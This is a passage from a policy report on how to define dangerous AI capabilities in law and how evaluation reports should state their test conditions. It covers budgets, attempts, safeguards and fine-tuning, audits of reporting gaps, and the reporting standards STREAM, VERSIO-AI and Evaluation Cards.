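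Leaving the conditions to developers creates a different problem, because penalties for breaking commitments encourage developers to make vague ones unless the regulator insists on detail. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that promises to spend $10,000 on fine-tuning in every test can be fined for skipping it, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate elicitation".

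Regulators can make open wording more predictable by publishing worked examples, as the FTC has long done in advertising law. They can also update the numbers in a definition faster than a legislature can, though the EU's experience shows they may not. California lawmakers removed from the bill a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and these will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

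The statute should probably describe the actor and leave a regulator to set the numbers. Who might misuse a model and how much risk the public should accept are political choices, and they change much more slowly than the cost of fine-tuning.

### Naming an actor and a budget

A drafter could define a dangerous capability along these lines:

> A model has a listed capability if five professional programmers could get it to complete at least half of the listed tasks within 12 months of its release, using the access the developer gives the public and spending no more than $10,000. The programmers may change prompts, add tools, try repeatedly, evade safeguards and, where their access allows, train the model further.

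In the notation used earlier for choosing test conditions, with b for the budget, the model has the capability if

the highest value of p(M, T, a, f), for any a in A with cost(a) ≤ b, is at least r.

A is the set of setups that the programmers' skills and access allow, f stands for the conditions they can't change, and r is 50%. The clause therefore covers any setup the team could try and afford, without listing every prompt or scaffold.

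A budget in dollars has an advantage over one in tokens or operations. When computing becomes cheaper, $10,000 pays for more of it, so the test becomes more demanding at the same rate as the threat. The 12-month period requires the evaluator to look ahead. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every h years, a team with b dollars in t years will be able to afford what now costs

b × 2^(t/h).

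With a halving time of one year, the evaluator should test with $20,000 today.

This affects the result of the test case. Suppose the team needs 100 attempts at $10 each, in addition to $10,000 of fine-tuning. The total is $11,000, which is over the limit at release. A year later the same work would cost $5,500, so the model would then have the capability under the clause. The drafter also has to decide how to treat shared work. Once somebody publishes a fine-tuned version, everyone else can get it for free, so the clause should count only what a new team would have to spend.

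Any exact limit gives developers an incentive to stay just on the safe side of it. A developer might stop testing once a model fails at $20,000, even if it would pass at $21,000. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring some tests at higher budgets, such as $50,000.

A developer also can't prove that no setup within the budget works, because there are too many to try. The law could instead require qualified people to search seriously for a minimum amount of working time. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. If an outsider later finds a setup within the budget that works, the developer should have to reassess the model but shouldn't be penalized for an honest search that missed it.

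Because the clause refers to the access the public gets, whether a model has the listed capability can change even if the model does not. If the company in the test case offers only a chat product without fine-tuning, its model may not have the capability. If the company later publishes the weights, the team could fine-tune the model, so the law should require a new assessment before publication, while the company can still decide not to publish.

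## What an evaluation report should state about its conditions

A reader can match a test result to a decision only if they know the conditions of the test, and most published results leave some of them out. In their "Frontier Lag" audit, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often this happens in academic research. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in general or well-known ones by name. Of the 112,303 records found, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and gave a numerical result.

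### Missing details in academic papers

To score so many papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract. It recorded which models the researchers had tested, which settings they mentioned, and whether they drew a conclusion about the tested model or about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked the AI model's labels against 231 papers they had labelled themselves.

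They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. This figure includes a correction for labelling errors. The AI model put about 42% of abstracts in this group, but in the checked sample it caught only about 75% of those that belonged there and wrongly added about 5% of the rest. If x is the true share, then

0.75x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.42,

which makes x about 53%. The published estimate comes from a more detailed version of the same correction. It also depends on human judgement, since relying on only one of the two researchers' labels would give either 50.2% or 58.6%.

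A program could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers. Of these, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Most papers (71.9%) described how the researchers prompted the model, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them. In total, 1.2% gave every setting that applied.

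The missing dates affected the audit itself. It mainly measures how far the tested model trailed the best one available at the time of the test. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing 180 days before publication. Under that assumption, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming a full year instead reduced the gap to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a usable date, although these may differ from the rest in other ways.

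The audit can't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, or that a newer model with better elicitation would have changed it. It records only whether researchers mentioned a setting, so a paper that fully describes a poor prompt passes. It also treats a general conclusion based on ten leading models the same as one based on a single weak model. The full texts lean towards medicine and education, and the search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers.

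Results published elsewhere have similar gaps. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 results from leaderboards, company blogs and other sources. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and developers reported none.

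### Developers' reports on dangerous capabilities

AI developers publish long reports when they release a model, often including tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion or a full point for meeting the more demanding version. The points measure how well the developer described the test, so a detailed account of a bad test can score highly.

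In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to respond.

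Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other 7, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion about risk. Results also varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

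In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but readers couldn't tell from that alone that it might hide o3's improvement.

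Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM. The three companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the comparison is better evidence of what was missing in early 2025 than of how well developers follow the standard now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### What the proposed standards require

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers. Three items are meant to be compulsory: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the claim is about the best available AI or something narrower. They estimate that most authors could cover all three in about two sentences. A separate full specification makes the version and the date compulsory instead, and they haven't yet reconciled the two documents. The date should be compulsory in both, because its absence caused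 so much trouble in their own audit.

For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues use software to combine published results with information about each model and benchmark, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. Readers can see which settings are missing and whether different organisations got different scores. The cards have separate views for researchers and for people such as policymakers.

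The US government's draft AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guidance for outside evaluators partly on the NIST draft and refers them to it for more detail on prompts, settings and scaffolds.

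Canada published broader advice for every kind of evaluator, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (AAIMES is a shorter name for the same international network.) It adds that evaluators should state whom the test is meant to represent, such as a typical user or a malicious one, and disclose their relationship with the developer, neither of which a list of settings would include.

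The table compares what these proposals require on three points. It leaves out AI 800-2, which overlaps heavily with the network's guidance.

| Proposal | Written for | Elicitation | Tools | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, minimum | AI developers and people who review their reports | Prompting method, scaffold, any fine-tuning | Whether the model had any, with a description for agents | No limit required |
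| STREAM, full credit | Same | How staff designed the prompts, and the fine-tuning data | Detailed description | Limit on tokens or time |
| VERSIO-AI | Authors, journal editors and peer reviewers | Prompting strategy and scaffold | Tools and information retrieval | Reasoning effort or budget, and number of runs |
| Evaluation Cards | People comparing published results | Prompt template | Not a main part of the check | Token limit and reasoning setting |
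| International network | Outside evaluators | Every setting tried, including rejected ones | Mostly left to guidance on agents | Reasoning effort and number of attempts |
| Canada's advice | All evaluators | Prompts and other settings | Enough detail to repeat the test | Not specified |

The biggest difference is in compute. A developer can meet STREAM's minimum on elicitation without giving a token limit, even though raising that limit greatly increased success in AISI's cybersecurity tests. None of the proposals clearly requires a report to state the cost in dollars, which a buyer needs, or the total staff time spent on elicitation. STREAM gives credit for stating how long testers spent trying to get past safeguards. Its model answer also gives the hours spent on other elicitation, but only as an example.

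Evaluators should also name the company that ran the model. The international network warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a shared database that supplies the test results for Evaluation Cards. Its maintainers found that model providers had named the platform serving the model only 2% of the time.

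### A short statement of conditions

Most of what readers need fits into ten items:

- **System and date:** the exact version, the provider and when the test took place.
- **Safeguards:** which ones were on, and what testers did to get past them.
- **Prompt and reasoning effort:** the prompt or an example of it, how testers chose it, and the effort setting.
- **Tools:** what the model could use, and the scaffold that connected it to them.
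- **Attempts:** how many the model had at each task, and which answer counted.
- **Token budget and cost:** the limit, and what it cost at the prices on that date.
- **Staff time:** hours spent on elicitation, and by people with what skills.
- **Fine-tuning:** the data and the cost, or "none".
- **Whom the conditions represent:** for example, office staff or a well-funded attacker.
- **What the testers did not try:** obvious changes that might have raised the score.

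Reporting how much staff time the testers spent and which changes they did not try matters most when a model fails, because a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability unless the testers made a serious effort to bring it out.

Here is the statement for the earlier invented example, in which one model looked for software flaws under four setups. The added details are also invented. All four setups used the same 400 tasks.

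| | Default app | Tools and tuned prompt | Ten attempts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | Version 2.1 in the provider's app, November 2–6, 2026 | Version 2.1 through the provider's paid interface, same week | Same | Altered copy of version 2.1, run by the developer, November 16–20 |
| Safeguards | On, no attempt to evade | On, no attempt to evade | Same | Removed |
| Prompt and effort | Requests written by 20 office staff, default effort | Best of 15 prompts on 100 separate tasks, high effort | Same | Same |
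| Tools | None | Code search and debugger | Same | Same |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | 10, any success counts | Same |
| Limit and cost per task | 1 million tokens, $0.20 | 5 million tokens, $1 | 50 million tokens, $10 | Same, plus $10,000 once for training |
| Staff time | None | 80 hours, two security engineers | Same 80 hours | 280 hours, same engineers and two specialists |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None | 3,000 solved examples |
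| Represents | Staff who get the app as it comes | A service that acts on one answer | A service that can check each answer | An attacker who has the weights |
| Not tried | Training the staff | Other scaffolds, higher limits | More than ten attempts | Removing safeguards without fine-tuning |
| Tasks solved | 31% | 48% | 66% | 74% |

The "not tried" entry in the last column shows that the rise from 66% to 74% doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards alone. The third column is also limited as evidence about a small business, which might not be able to spare two security engineers for a week.

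The report should also give a margin of error. With 400 tasks, each of these scores has a margin of about 4 or 5 points as an estimate of how the model would do on similar flaws. In a smaller example from Canada's advice, 83 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a rate of anywhere from 74% to 89%. The evaluator should state whether the margin is for these exact tasks or for the wider range of similar ones, a distinction NIST makes.

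The evaluator needs fuller records than the statement contains. The international network recommends keeping the version of the test code and the complete logs of each run, labelled as trial, tuning or final test. Someone who doubts the 48% can then check whether the model failed to find the flaws or the debugger crashed.

### Results at several budgets

The statement gives results at $1 and $10 per task. A company that can spend $4 still doesn't know what to expect, and the evaluator can tell it without running any more tests. If the model solved a task in c of its n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

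1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n. For a task that the model solved in 2 of 10 attempts, this gives 20% for one attempt, 67% for four and 100% for all ten. Averaging over all the tasks gives the expected result for each number of attempts.

Suppose the model solved 144 of the 400 tasks every time, 40 of them eight times out of ten, and 80 of them two times out of ten. It never solved the remaining 136. The results would be as follows:

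| Attempts | Cost per task | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 48% |
| 2 | $2 | 53% |
| 4 | $4 | 59% |
| 5 | $5 | 62% |
| 8 | $8 | 66% |
| 10 | $10 | 66% |

By the earlier standard of 60%, the model "can" find flaws for a company with $5 per task but not for one with $4. Reporting only a score of 66% would have misled the company with $4, and reporting only 48% would have misled the one with $5. If prices halve, the companies can afford eight and ten attempts, and both can expect about 66% according to the table. In the table, the second $5 adds only about 4 points, so someone with $20 shouldn't expect a much higher score from more attempts of the same kind.

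Evaluators can do something similar for the token limit on each attempt. If they record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, they can count the successes that came within any lower limit. This works only if the model would have behaved the same way under that limit. A model told it has 5 million tokens may explore more slowly than one told to finish within 1 million, so evaluators should rerun a few tasks at the lower limit to check.

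If success is still rising at the highest budget tested, as it was in AISI's cybersecurity tests, readers should treat the top score as a lower bound. If it has levelled off, a larger budget is unlikely to raise it without a better scaffold or prompt.

A table of results at several budgets can still mislead readers if other conditions also change. One of STREAM's example answers lists three invented results for the same model: 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with a higher resource limit as well. But the last figure scores only the best of five answers, while the first two are averages. A reader can't tell how much of the final 11-point rise came from the higher limit rather than from picking the best answer. An attacker who can't recognise the best answer would get only part of that gain.

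### Keeping the estimate and the margin apart

When a test informs a decision about safeguards, the evaluator may want to add a safety margin. The report should list each step, so that readers with other purposes can remove the margin. For the fine-tuned model, it might look like this:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Measured result | 74% |
| Expected gain from a better scaffold, which an attacker would have time to build | +4 points |
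| Best estimate for this attacker | 78% |
| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | 5 points |
| Margin if an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate | +6.4 points |
| Figure for planning safeguards | 84.4% |

The margin follows the quantile rule for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. Someone who considers an underestimate 19 times as bad as an overestimate would replace 6.4 points with 8.2 and plan for 86.2%. A researcher tracking progress would use the 74%, because the later steps rest on judgements that may change between reports. If another team builds the better scaffold and finds that it adds 9 points, readers can correct the second line.

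The evaluation report should also state its estimate separately from the decision, so that readers don't mistake a precaution for a finding, as a news report did with OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent.

Evaluators can also make their conclusions easier to check by setting thresholds before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has that skill. Unless the report explains this, readers might assume that a score of 61% is as strong a sign of danger as 59% is of safety.

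### Secrecy, cost and headlines

Some details could help attackers. A criminal learns little from knowing that a test used ten attempts and 50 million tokens, but could copy a prompt that got past a filter or the examples used for fine-tuning. Even knowing that $10,000 of fine-tuning was enough might encourage someone to try. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out of the public report without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party.

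Canada advises giving the public enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments access to more sensitive material, and the developer the full details of any weakness so that they can fix it. Evaluators may also need to keep test questions private, because developers could end up training later models on them.

Readers then have to trust the third party, and a statement that it "reviewed the elicitation" gives them little basis for doing so. The statement should specify what the reviewers saw and whether the testers' effort matched that of the attacker in the threat model. Outside review can improve the public account of secret evidence, as when METR suggested a more informative wording for Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up.

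Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have omitted elicitation details partly because these are commercially valuable. But a company can report its token limit, cost and staff hours without publishing its scaffold. It could also run the same test with a public scaffold and report both scores. Outsiders could then reproduce one result, and the gap between the scores would show how much the company's own methods add.

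The main concern for small evaluators is cost, and the international network hasn't settled which practices they should put first when money is short. Writing the statement adds little cost because anyone who has run a test already knows the version, the date, the prompt and the number of attempts, but testing more setups is expensive. An evaluator who can afford only one should choose the setup that fits the most important decision and list the others under "not tried".

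Shared records can spare small evaluators from running some tests. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the results in its database could cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. According to IBM Research, contributors can leave fields blank, and software automatically converts results from three common testing programs. Allowing blank fields helps the database grow, but evaluators may still have to rerun a test if its record lacks a date or prompt.

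Finally, a careful statement of conditions doesn't help people who read only the headline. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini on medical cases without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis. The newspaper broadened the claim slightly, but the researchers had already left out the model's name and every condition. Since about half of the abstracts in the audit drew general conclusions, authors could prevent many of these errors themselves.

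People can drop a condition even when the researchers stated it clearly, as happened with Fort's result on the FreeBSD flaw. The best protection is to put the most important conditions in the same sentence as the result: "With ten attempts at $1 each, version 2.1 found 66% of the flaws at least once." A journalist may cut the first half of that sentence, but readers will still learn which model was tested and that it missed about a third of the flaws.
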